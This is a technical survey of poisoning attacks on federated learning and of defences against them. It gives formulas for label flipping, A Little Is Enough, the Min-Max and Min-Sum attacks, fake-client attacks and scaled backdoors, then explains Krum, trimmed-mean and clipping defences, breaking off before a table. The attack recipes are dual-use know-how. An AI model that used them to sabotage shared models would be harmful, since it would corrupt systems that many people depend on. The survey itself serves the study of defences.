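# Detecting malicious participants in federated learning by feature geometry and by contribution

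## How federated learning works and what the server sees

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. Each owner, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the copies into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where the useful data may include everything a person types, including passwords. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google later used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

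The server cannot check the clients' data, because the data stay with the clients, so a client can return a result meant to do harm. A malicious client may try to lower the shared model's overall accuracy (an untargeted attack), plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger, or claim credit for work it did not do. Some defences limit how far any one client can move the shared model. Others look for poisoned models by examining how each model arranges the features of its inputs, or estimate what each client adds to the shared model and reject those that make it worse. Most of the evidence on these defences comes from simulations, usually of image classification, in which the researchers control every client.

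### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model, a long list of parameters $w_t$. It picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them $w_t$. Client $k$ starts from these parameters and runs stochastic gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples: it takes many small steps, each of which lowers the model's error on a small batch of data. It then returns its local model $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server averages what it receives:

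$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k},\qquad n=\sum_k n_k .$$

The sums run over the clients picked for that round, and a client with twice the data gets twice the weight. The difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ is the client's update. Since the weights add up to one, the server gets the same global model if it averages the updates and adds the result to $w_t$. McMahan and colleagues call this rule federated averaging, or FedAvg. Experimenters often weight all clients equally instead, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences.

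Every round of FedAvg starts the clients from the same parameters, because averaging neural networks that started from different ones can fail. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training pairs of handwritten-digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images each. Averaging two classifiers that started from different random parameters gave a bad model, but when the two started from the same parameters, their average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either one.

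The server can learn about a client's data without receiving it. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, built a teaching example with ten clients who hold between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches each. The server has the network's architecture, the current global model, the clients' learning rate, each client's number of examples and, in one experiment, a single client's update. It receives no sketches or labels. From one update, made by a single training step on five sketches, it identified the five classes the client held, though the drawings it reconstructed were poor copies. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates. This hides each client's update, but most detection methods rely on inspecting individual updates.

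### What one oversized update does to the mean

Suppose a model has one parameter and five clients hold 100 examples each, so every weight is 1/5. Four clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. If the fifth is honest and sends 0.8, the mean is 1.0 and the parameter rises by 1. If the fifth instead sends −14.2, the sum is −10, the mean is −2 and the parameter falls by 2, even though the other four updates were positive.

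The attacker can choose the result exactly. To make the average equal any target $T$, a client with weight $\alpha_m$ sends

$$\Delta_m=\frac{1}{\alpha_m}\Big(T-\sum_{u\neq m}\alpha_u\Delta_u\Big).$$

*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) takes this result from earlier work by Blanchard and colleagues. The result holds for every fixed weighted average. Weighting clients by data size can increase the damage, because the server has no data with which to check how many examples a client holds. If the fifth client claims 600 examples, its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and an update of about −4.0 does the same damage as −14.2 did before.

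The formula requires the sum of everyone else's updates, which a client does not normally see. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out that an attacker can often estimate this sum. Late in training, the updates change little from one round to the next, so the attacker can subtract its own part from the last change in the global model and use the remainder. They expect the distortion to last only a few rounds, perhaps one, unless the attacker keeps it up.

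Comparing each client's update with the mean does not solve the problem, because malicious updates shift the mean too. *FedReason* (2026), which proposes letting a language model decide how to combine updates, simulates seven honest clients and three that reverse the direction of their updates. The model trained with FedAvg performed no better than chance. The three malicious updates were large enough to dominate the mean, so each honest update pointed away from the mean of the other clients' updates. A check based on that comparison flagged all seven honest clients.

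### Uneven data

Honest updates differ because clients hold different data, so a server cannot simply reject whatever stands out. For example, one phone's photographs might be mostly of children and another's mostly of food. Papers call such data non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". McMahan and colleagues write that the error on one client's data may then be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the error over all clients.

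The effect on an update is easy to follow in a classifier's last layer. For each class this layer has a parameter called a bias, which raises or lowers that class's score on every input. Perifanis and Pavlidis give the gradient of the bias for class $c$ over $n$ examples, where $p_i^{(c)}$ is the probability the model assigns to class $c$ on example $i$ and $y_i$ is the example's label:

$$g_b^{(c)}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(p_i^{(c)}-\mathbf 1[y_i=c]\Big).$$

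The gradient for a class's bias in the output layer is the average probability the model assigns to the class minus the class's share of the client's data, and training moves the bias in the opposite direction. Suppose an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%. An honest client whose sketches are 35% suns pushes the "sun" bias up in proportion to the difference, 0.25, while an equally honest client with no suns pushes it down in proportion to 0.10.

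Most simulations set this unevenness on a continuous scale, using the method in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019). For each client, the method draws the share of each class at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much the class mix varies between clients, from a single class per client as $\alpha$ approaches zero to the same mix for every client as $\alpha$ grows very large.

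Hsu and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each, none of them malicious. With five clients per round and one pass over the local data, FedAvg's test accuracy fell to around 35% when the classes were spread most unevenly across clients, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on all the data in one place. Part of this drop came from the averaging rule, since accuracy in the same setting stayed above 75% when the server carried some of its previous update into each new one.

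Papers describe the same value of $\alpha$ differently. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats $\alpha = 0.5$ as severe unevenness, while *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) treats 0.5 as moderate and 0.1 as severe. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) measures unevenness more directly, by adding up the absolute differences between a client's class shares and those of the whole population. The sum is 0 for a client whose shares match the population's and can never exceed 2. A client that holds only one of ten equally common classes scores 1.8.

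The usual Dirichlet simulation varies only the mix of classes between clients. Real clients also differ within a class, as when two people write the same digit with a different slant. A defence that copes with a small $\alpha$ may still have trouble with these within-class differences.

### Embeddings and class centres

A neural-network classifier works in two stages. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *FedGraM*, a defence that relies on this split, write it as

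$$F(w;x)=g\big(v;\,f(\phi;x)\big).$$

The representation layers $f$, with parameters $\phi$, turn an input $x$ into a list of numbers called its embedding. The decision layers $g$, with parameters $v$, turn the embedding into a choice of class. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch classifier, an embedding has 1,280 numbers. The decision layer has 12,810 parameters, about 1.3% of the network's total, so the representation layers hold nearly everything the network has learned about shapes.

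Training pulls the embeddings of one class together and pushes different classes apart. The mean embedding of a class is its class centre. With $D_c$ as the set of available inputs of class $c$, the centre and the distance between two centres are

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c} f(\phi;x),\qquad d(c,c')=\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert_2 .$$

If embeddings had only two numbers, each image would be a dot on a sheet of graph paper. Three cat pictures at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 3) would have their centre at (2, 4). If the centre of three dog pictures were (5, 4) and that of three truck pictures were (10, 10), cats would be 3 units from dogs and 10 from trucks, as expected. But many methods measure the angle between centres as seen from the origin, and by angle the cats are closer to the trucks (18 degrees) than to the dogs (25 degrees). Two defences that compare the separation of feature centres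 can therefore rank the same models differently if they measure separation differently.

The server can compute class centres for any local model it receives if it has inputs to feed in. Clients do not send their inputs, so the server must either hold a small reference data set or ask the clients to send their class centres, which are then called prototypes.

### What an attacker controls, knows and holds

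The weakest attacker controls only data. It might relabel images on its own device and let the normal software train on them. A stronger one controls the training procedure, such as the learning rate or the quantity that training minimises. The strongest writes the update directly and can send any numbers. The literature calls this kind of client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing that also covers broken hardware and software bugs. A Byzantine client is stronger because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues explain, an update that comes from training has to be one that some data set could produce, while an update written by hand, like the one in the example above, need not be.

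Attackers with the same capabilities can differ in what they know. An attacker who can write updates sees the global model whenever the server picks one of its clients, and it knows the data on the clients it controls. Some published attacks assume much more. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues includes attacks that require the honest clients' updates from the same round, attacks whose malicious clients share their updates with one another, and attacks tailored to the server's aggregation rule. An attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack to evade it is called adaptive.

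Attackers also differ in the share of clients they control. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) covers simulated systems of 40 to 300 clients, of which 5% to 45% are malicious. Wu and colleagues use 500 clients and 10% by default. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such shares unrealistic for phones, since a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million devices. For such systems, they argue for a malicious share of at most 0.1% when the attacker controls only the clients' training data and 0.01% when it writes their updates. These limits do not apply to a group of a few hospitals or banks, where one malicious member is already a large share.

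The percentage of clients that are malicious can mislead in two further ways. First, when only some clients are sampled each round, the malicious share varies from round to round. Shrestha and Joshi simulate 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and pick ten per round. On average two of those picked are malicious, but by simple counting about 1.8% of rounds contain five or more, or roughly two in a run of 100. A rule that needs an honest majority has no guarantee in those rounds. Second, the effect of an attack depends on what data the malicious clients hold. When Perifanis and Pavlidis had malicious clients relabel circles as donuts, five malicious clients out of ten had no effect because they held only 21% of the circles. A different three, with 64% of the circles, made the final model mistake 12.6% of circles for donuts.

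### Measures of attack and defence

Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on data that no client trained on, and an untargeted attack succeeds to the extent that it lowers this accuracy. Wu and colleagues report the highest accuracy the global model reaches at any point in training, while Shrestha and Joshi report its accuracy after the last round. Reporting only the highest accuracy can hide a later collapse.

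A backdoor barely changes a model's accuracy, so its effect is measured by the backdoor success rate. This is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, excluding inputs that already belong to that class. In the sketch experiment, backdoor training by three of the ten clients raised this rate from 0.4% with no attack to 21.9%, while accuracy on ordinary sketches fell from 97.64% to 97.34%.

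Evaluating methods that reject clients or their updates requires two more measures. The false positive rate is the share of honest clients or updates that the server rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious ones that it accepts. Shrestha and Joshi tested a screening rule on handwritten digits against clients that shift every label by one. At $\alpha = 0.5$, its false positive rate was 9.7% and its false negative rate was 4.2%. At $\alpha = 0.1$, they rose to 23.1% and 11.5%. Honest clients outnumber malicious ones four to one in this simulation, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ about half of all rejected updates came from honest clients.

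High accuracy does not imply good detection, either. In the same experiment at $\alpha = 0.1$, a method that only gave distrusted clients less weight accepted every malicious update (a false negative rate of 100%), yet its final accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 95.3% for the screening rule.

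## How malicious participants poison the shared model

The aim of an attack largely determines what evidence it leaves. An attacker who wants to ruin the global model has to lower its accuracy, and a server with test data will detect the drop even if it cannot identify the client responsible. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. A client that only wants credit may return a good model that it did nothing to improve.

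Most of the attacks described here date from 2018 to 2022, and researchers still use them as standard tests. Wu and colleagues evaluated their 2025 defence against nine attacks from that period. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new attack and compares it with label flipping, the simplest of them.

### Label flipping

Label flipping requires no access to the training software. The attacker gives its own examples wrong labels and lets the client train as usual. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) uses a fixed rule that changes label $l$ to $L-l-1$, where the $L$ classes are numbered from 0 to $L-1$. For handwritten digits, 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. In dynamic label flipping, which Wu and colleagues take from Shejwalkar and colleagues, the malicious clients first train a model on the correctly labelled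 data they have, then relabel each example with the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

Sun and colleagues argue that label flipping is easy to detect because it changes the mix of labels on a client, which is true when the client's data are uneven. A client with 35% zeros and no nines appears, after flipping, to hold 35% nines and no zeros, and the biases in its output layer shift accordingly. But a client with equally many examples of every digit still has equally many after the fixed rule is applied, so its first training step moves the biases exactly as training on the true labels would. The evidence is then in the weights that connect features to classes. The features may change less, because the fixed rule only renames the classes and training still pushes the network to separate zeros from ones.

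The damage from label flipping depends on the aggregation rule and the data. Fang and colleagues measured it in simulations with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, using three rules that limit the influence of outliers. Krum adopts the single local model closest to its neighbours, the trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging, and the median takes the middle value. For a neural network that classifies digits, label flipping raised the error rate from 6% to 16% under the median and from 6% to 7% under the trimmed mean, but did not raise it under Krum. On microscope images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients, it raised the error rate under the trimmed mean from 17% to 37%.

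Sun and colleagues also limit the attacker to changing data, but their attacker generates new training examples with a diffusion model, which creates data by removing noise step by step. An adjustable setting controls how strongly the examples poison the training. In their own tests on five data sets and against eleven defences, this attack lowered accuracy more than the earlier attacks did and left fewer anomalies in the local models.

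### A Little Is Enough

An attacker who can write updates directly does not have to send extreme ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, proposed shifting every parameter by an amount small enough that many honest clients deviate further. For each parameter $j$, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values. It can do this from the clients it controls if their data resemble everyone else's. Every malicious client then sends

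$$\mu_j - z\,\sigma_j .$$

The size of $z$ comes from counting a majority. With $n$ clients, $m$ of them malicious, the attacker needs $h$ honest clients on its side of the mean to make up a majority, and it picks the largest $z$ that satisfies the second condition:

$$h=\Big\lfloor \frac n2+1\Big\rfloor-m,\qquad \Phi(z)<\frac{n-m-h}{n-m}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. With 50 clients, 12 of them malicious, a majority is 26, so $h=26-12=14$. The right-hand side is 24/38, or about 0.63, which gives $z\approx0.34$. On average, 14 of the 38 honest clients send a value below the malicious one and 24 send a value above it. If the server sorts all 50 values, the malicious ones occupy places 15 to 26. The median lies between the values in places 25 and 26, which are both malicious, so the attacker sets it.

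Wu and colleagues give the formula in this form. The February 2019 version of the paper has $(n-h)/n$ on the right-hand side, which would give about 0.58 in the same example. Dividing by the number of honest clients fits the argument better, since only honest clients can fall on either side of the malicious value.

The malicious update also looks normal as a whole. An honest client typically deviates from the mean by about one standard deviation in each parameter, so its total distance from the mean is about $\sqrt{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$. The malicious update is only 0.34 times as far away. Krum selects an update with close neighbours, so it tends to choose the malicious one. Plain averaging is affected less because the honest clients dilute the shift to 12/50 of its size, or about 0.08 standard deviations.

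Baruch and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 51 machines with similar data and had 20% of the machines shift every parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The attack cut this by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean and 66% under Krum. However, one standard deviation is well above the shift that either version of the formula allows for so few attackers, so these results do not show how much damage the smaller shift would do.

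The attack is stronger when honest clients' updates differ more, as the abstract of the published version of *A Little Is Enough* notes, because a larger standard deviation lets the attacker alter updates more without standing out. Uneven data should therefore help the attacker. Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean. As they made the data more uneven by lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 10 to 0.2, accuracy under this attack fell from 57.6% to 43.8%. Under label flipping it fell only from 72.7% to 66.5%, so the attack, rather than the uneven data alone, probably caused most of the larger drop.

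The updates still contain one piece of evidence, because all malicious clients in the basic attack send identical values. Wu and colleagues found more evidence in the features by passing one image of each class through every local model and measuring the angles between the embeddings. Throughout training, the malicious models were among the 30% that separated the classes least.

### Pushing against the honest updates

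*A Little Is Enough* ignores the direction in which honest training is moving the model. Fang and colleagues use that direction. Let $s_j$ be $+1$ if parameter $j$ of the global model would rise in this round without an attack, and $-1$ if it would fall. The attacker chooses its malicious models to maximise

$$\sum_j s_j\,(w_j-w'_j),$$

where $w$ is the global model the server would compute without the attack and $w'$ is the one it computes with it. The solution depends on the server's aggregation rule.

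An attacker can shift the trimmed mean by sending values just outside the honest range, on the side opposite to the honest direction. Suppose eight honest clients send the values 1 through 8 for one parameter, and two malicious clients send values just below 1. The server trims two values at each end, which removes both malicious values but also removes 7 and 8. The remaining values average 3.5, while the honest mean is 4.5. Values far below 1 would have the same effect but would be easier to spot, so the attacker stays close to the honest range.

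Against Krum, the attacker must get one of its own models selected. It starts from the current global model and moves every parameter by the same amount $\lambda$, opposite to the direction in which honest updates would move it. It tries a large $\lambda$ first and halves it until Krum would select the result. The other malicious clients send near-copies of this model to give it close neighbours. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum adds up the squared distances from each model to its 78 nearest neighbours. For the malicious model, 19 of these neighbours are near-copies at almost no distance, so it has to be reasonably close to only 59 honest models.

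In the digit experiment above, these tailored attacks did far more damage than label flipping. Attackers who saw only the models on their own clients raised the error rate from 11% to 75% under Krum, from 6% to 14% under the trimmed mean and from 6% to 28% under the median. Attackers who saw every client's model raised it to 77%, 23% and 32%. Updates that Fang and colleagues drew at random from the range of honest values had almost no effect, so the damage came from the choice of direction.

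The attacker in these experiments knew the aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues report that an attack designed for one rule can also work against another, to varying degrees. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) disagree in *Manipulating the Byzantine*. They write that the Fang attacks have no noticeable impact when the attacker doesn't know the rule, and that they do poorly when client data are either evenly mixed or highly imbalanced. In later tests by Wu and colleagues, the version designed for the trimmed mean severely damaged plain averaging, which supports Fang and colleagues' claim in at least one case.

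Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed two attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, for an attacker who does not know the rule. They reason that any robust rule must distrust updates far from the others, so the attacker should go as far as it can without standing out by distance. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the mean of the honest updates the attacker knows or can estimate. A common form of the attack moves from this mean in the opposite direction:

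$$\Delta_m=\bar\Delta-\gamma\,\frac{\bar\Delta}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

Min-Max uses the largest $\gamma$ for which the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i\lVert\Delta_m-\Delta_i\rVert\le\max_{i,j}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert .$$

In Min-Sum, the attacker instead keeps the sum of squared distances from its update to all honest updates no larger than the largest such sum for any honest update.

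These limits allow a lot of harm when a model has many parameters. Suppose each honest update differs from the mean by a vector of length $R$, and these vectors are roughly at right angles to one another and to the mean, as random vectors in many dimensions are. Two honest updates are then $\sqrt2R$ apart. The malicious update is $\sqrt{\gamma^2+R^2}$ from each of them, so the attacker can set $\gamma=R$. Honest deviations mostly cancel because they point in different directions, but malicious clients all deviate in the same harmful direction. If malicious clients have combined weight $a$, they shorten the average update by $aR$, and they reverse it if $aR$ is greater than the length of $\bar\Delta$. Uneven data increase $R$, so they help this attack too.

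Once $\gamma$ is greater than the length of $\bar\Delta$, the malicious update in such an attack points exactly away from the honest mean. The server can use this direction to detect the attack only if it has an independent way to estimate the honest direction.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report a CIFAR-10 test in which attackers could not see the honest clients' updates. Their attack, which was designed without knowledge of the server's aggregation rule, reduced accuracy by 44.5%, compared with 30.0% for *A Little Is Enough* and 11.8% for the Fang attack. Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *PoisonedFL* (2024) coordinates malicious updates across many rounds, and *XFED* (2026) proposes an attack in which malicious clients do not collude.

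### Fake clients without data

An attacker may have no training data at all. In MPAF, short for "model poisoning attack based on fake clients", the attacker registers fake clients and picks a model that performs badly, for example one with random parameters $w_{\text{bad}}$. In every round each fake client sends

$$\Delta_m=\lambda\,(w_{\text{bad}}-w_t),$$

a magnified version of the difference between the bad model and the current global model. If fake clients have 10% of the total weight and $\lambda=10$, the factors cancel and plain averaging carries the global model all the way to the bad one in a single round, apart from what the honest updates add. A smaller $\lambda$ takes longer, but the fake clients always pull towards the same target, so their effects accumulate.

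MPAF requires less knowledge than the other attacks on updates, but its updates are less disguised. They are magnified, which makes them unusually long. The fake clients all send the same update in each round, and their updates point toward the same target throughout training, whereas honest updates change as the model learns.

### How much damage the untargeted attacks do

Wu and colleagues ran all these attacks in one simulation, which makes their strength easier to compare. They split CIFAR-10 among 500 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 1, made 10% of the clients malicious and sampled 10% of all clients each round. The table gives the highest test accuracy the global model reached during training, which can hide a later collapse in accuracy.

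| Attack | What the attacker changes | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Label flipping | Labels | 71.3% | 72.4% |
| Dynamic label flipping | Labels | 73.4% | 71.7% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | Update | 66.7% | 57.3% |
| Fang, designed for the trimmed mean | Update | 38.7% | 66.0% |
| Min-Max | Update | 48.6% | 61.1% |
| Min-Sum | Update | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| MPAF | Update | 28.5% | 58.4% |

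No defence in these tests exceeded 74.7% accuracy with the same data split, which suggests that either form of label flipping lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. Good performance against label flipping alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence works in this setting.

How the other attacks rank by harm depends on the aggregation rule, so no single attack can represent the rest. *A Little Is Enough* is the mildest attack on updates under plain averaging but the most harmful under the trimmed mean. Min-Sum brings accuracy under plain averaging close to the 10% expected from guessing, yet it is one of the milder update attacks under the trimmed mean.

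### Backdoors and other targeted attacks

To plant a backdoor, a malicious client adds a trigger, such as a bright square in one corner, to some of its training images and gives those images the label it wants. It also trains on ordinary images with their correct labels, so its poisoned local model $X$ learns the backdoor but still works well on images without the trigger.

Averaging would normally weaken the backdoor, because most clients send models without it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), whose *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* is the source of the standard scaling attack, dealt with this by enlarging the malicious update. If the malicious client has weight $\alpha_m$, it sends

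$$\Delta_m=\frac{1}{\alpha_m}\,(X-w_t).$$

This is the formula from the earlier example of an oversized update, without the term for the other clients. With ten equally weighted clients, the attacker multiplies its update by ten. The server's average then divides it by ten, so the new global model is $X$ plus the honest clients' contribution. That contribution is small late in training, so the backdoor survives almost intact. The method's weakness is that the update is unusually long, and a server can measure or cap its length without looking at any data.

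In a distributed backdoor attack, the attacker splits the trigger into parts and gives each malicious client one part. For example, four clients might each train on images with one of four short bars, all with the same target label. The attacker later shows the global model all four bars at once. Because each local model learns only a piece of the trigger, the attack is harder to spot from any single client. Wu and colleagues tested a version in which the clients still scale their updates, and compared it with ordinary scaling against the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data (Dirichlet parameter 0.2). The distributed backdoor succeeded on 9.2% of triggered images, compared with 2.8% for ordinary scaling.

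Baruch and colleagues planted backdoors without oversized updates. Their attacker trains on images containing a trigger, with a penalty for moving far from the honest mean, measured in standard deviations. It then clips every parameter to within $z$ standard deviations of that mean. They used $z=0.2$ and 12 malicious machines out of 51. The trigger was a bright 5-by-5-pixel square, meant to make the model classify any image as class 0. On handwritten digits, the backdoor worked on about 100% of triggered images under the trimmed mean and Krum, while accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to about 95%. Under plain averaging, it worked on only 36.9% because the honest machines diluted it. When they allowed larger changes, it worked on 100% under plain averaging too, with a clean accuracy of 95.6%.

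Accuracy on clean data does not reveal a backdoor because the test images contain no trigger. Honest training does not reliably remove the backdoor either, since honest clients have no correctly labelled triggered images to train on. A server that checks features by computing class centres from clean images may also miss it. The centres may be well separated because the poisoned model still distinguishes the classes, and the trigger may move an embedding only when it is present in the image.

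A backdoor can lower the model's accuracy when the task is hard for the network. In the CIFAR-10 version of the experiment, clean accuracy fell from 59.6% to 55.6% under the trimmed mean and to 52.5% under Krum. The published abstract of *A little is enough* (2019) also reports a loss on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Baruch and colleagues argue that a server operator training a new model would probably not find such a loss suspicious, because they would not know what accuracy to expect.

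Some targeted attacks need no trigger. The attacker relabels one class as another and leaves the other classes alone, as in the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, where circles were relabelled as donuts. In a test with ten equally common classes, a model that got every image of one class wrong would lose at most ten percentage points of overall accuracy. If it got an eighth of them wrong, it would lose little more than one point. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would show the problem much more clearly than overall accuracy does.

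Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) developed this approach in *PoiCGAN* for industrial image classification, such as finding defects in products. They train a generator network to produce altered images of one class labelled as another, and they limit how long the generator trains so that the resulting local model does not look too unusual. They report that attack success improved by an average of 83.97% over the attacks they compared it with, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than 8.87%.

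### Clients that want credit

Some clients misbehave to collect a reward rather than to harm the model. Federated learning may offer participants a payment or access to the finished model, and a free-rider tries to get this reward by returning something that looks like an update without training on useful data. The simplest method is to send back the global model unchanged, which amounts to an update of zero. A more careful free-rider adds a little random noise or repeats the last change in the global model, which it can work out from two successive rounds.

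A free-rider that sends an empty update usually slows training. If four clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and a free-rider sends zero, all with equal weight, the mean is 0.84, compared with 1.05 for the four honest clients alone. If updates are instead weighted by claimed data size, and the free-rider falsely claims 600 examples while the others have 100 each, the mean falls to 0.42. Any payment based on data size would also go mostly to the free-rider.

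An exact copy of the global model is easy to recognise, but a disguised one is harder to detect. The free-rider's model has nearly the same accuracy and class centres as the current global model, while an honest client with only two or three classes may return a model that has become worse at all the others. A server that ranked clients by accuracy or by feature-centre separation could therefore place the free-rider above the honest client. The missing training shows up more clearly in how the update behaves. Liu and colleagues describe a defence by Al Mallah and colleagues that assumes attackers write their updates without training, and monitors how each client's model develops to find them.

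A client can also do some real training and then adjust its update to inflate its contribution score. Unlike an untargeted attacker, such a client benefits when the global model does well, so a drop in accuracy is not a reliable sign of this manipulation.

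## The case for limiting every participant's influence

A server can protect the global model without deciding which clients are malicious if it combines updates using a rule that prevents any small group of clients from moving the result far, whatever they send. Because the server excludes no one, it cannot wrongly exclude an honest client. It also needs no data of its own, unlike FLTrust, which compares every update with one that the server computes from reference data. The protection does not depend on a list of known attacks. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves its guarantee against attackers who know the rule, see every honest update and work together.

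### Median and trimmed mean

The simplest rules of this kind are the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, which treat each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much each rule reduces accuracy.

In a small example, a model has two parameters and five equally weighted clients. Four clients are honest and send the updates A = (1, 2), B = (2, 2), C = (2, 3) and D = (4, 1), whose mean is (2.25, 2). D differs from the others because that client has unusual data. The fifth client, M, is malicious and sends (−9, −8), which brings the plain mean of all five updates to (0, 0) and stops training.

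For the first parameter, the server receives −9, 1, 2, 2 and 4. The median is 2. If the server drops the lowest and highest values, 1, 2 and 2 remain, and their mean is 1.67. For the second parameter, it receives −8, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the median is again 2 and the trimmed mean 1.67.

M gains nothing by sending more extreme numbers. Any value of 1 or less has the same effect on the trimmed mean as −9 or −8. If M pushes upwards instead, it can raise the trimmed mean to at most 2.67 in the first parameter and 2.33 in the second. The median stays at (2, 2) whatever M sends.

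### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum compares whole updates and selects one of them. Blanchard and colleagues first considered a simpler rule, which picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two colluding attackers can defeat the simpler rule. One sends a huge update that moves the mean of all updates far away, and the other sends an update at that mean, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance.

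Krum closes this gap by ignoring distant updates. Suppose there are $n$ clients and the server prepares for $f$ malicious ones. For each update $\Delta_i$, let $N_i$ be the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to it. Krum computes the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

and adopts the update with the lowest score. In the example $n=5$ and $f=1$, so each score adds up two squared distances.

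| Client | Update | Two smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 (to B), 2 (to C) | 3 |
| B | (2, 2) | 1 (to A), 1 (to C) | 2 |
| C | (2, 3) | 1 (to B), 2 (to A) | 3 |
| D | (4, 1) | 5 (to B), 8 (to C) | 13 |
| M | (−9, −8) | 200 (to A), 221 (to B) | 421 |

Krum adopts B's update, (2, 2).

The guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so 100 clients can include at most 48 malicious ones. Of the $n-f-2$ neighbours of any update, at most $f$ are malicious, so at least $n-2f-2$ are honest, and the condition makes that number at least one. A malicious update therefore has to lie near some honest update to be selected.

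Adopting a single update discards the work of every other participant, so Multi-Krum averages the $q$ updates with the lowest scores. With $q=4$ in the example, it averages A, B, C and D and recovers the honest mean exactly. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved a guarantee for a slightly altered version that tolerates any $f<n/2$. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) presents its proof as the first for Multi-Krum, with bounds never worse than Krum's.

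### The geometric median and norm clipping

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Because the distances are not squared, each update pulls the result towards itself with the same force, however far away it is. In the example, the geometric median is again (2, 2). The pulls from A, C, D and M partly cancel there, and the remaining pull is too weak to move the result away from B.

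Norm clipping keeps the ordinary average but shortens any update whose length exceeds a cap $C$:

$$\Delta_i\;\rightarrow\;\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\Big)\,\Delta_i .$$

A client with weight $\alpha_i$ can then contribute at most $\alpha_i C$ to the average. With a cap of $C = 5$, all four honest updates pass unchanged and M's shrinks to about (−3.7, −3.3). The mean becomes (1.05, 0.94), which points in roughly the right direction but is less than half as long as the honest mean. Clipping takes the least computation of these rules. It weakens attacks that rely on enlarged updates, such as the standard backdoor scaling attack, but does not stop a harmful update of normal length.

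### What the theorems guarantee

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, put many of these rules on one scale. Let $S$ be any group of $n-f$ clients, with mean update $\bar\Delta_S$. A rule with output $A$ has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every such group,

$$\lVert A-\bar\Delta_S\rVert^2\le\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert\Delta_i-\bar\Delta_S\rVert^2 .$$

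The honest clients form one of these groups, though the server does not know which. The squared error of the result is therefore at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. In the example, the honest variance is 1.69 and the squared error of the trimmed mean is 0.45. Their ratio is 0.27, well below the theorem's upper bound of 2.67.

The table gives the proven bounds for 100 clients. The version of Krum here counts slightly more neighbours than the original.

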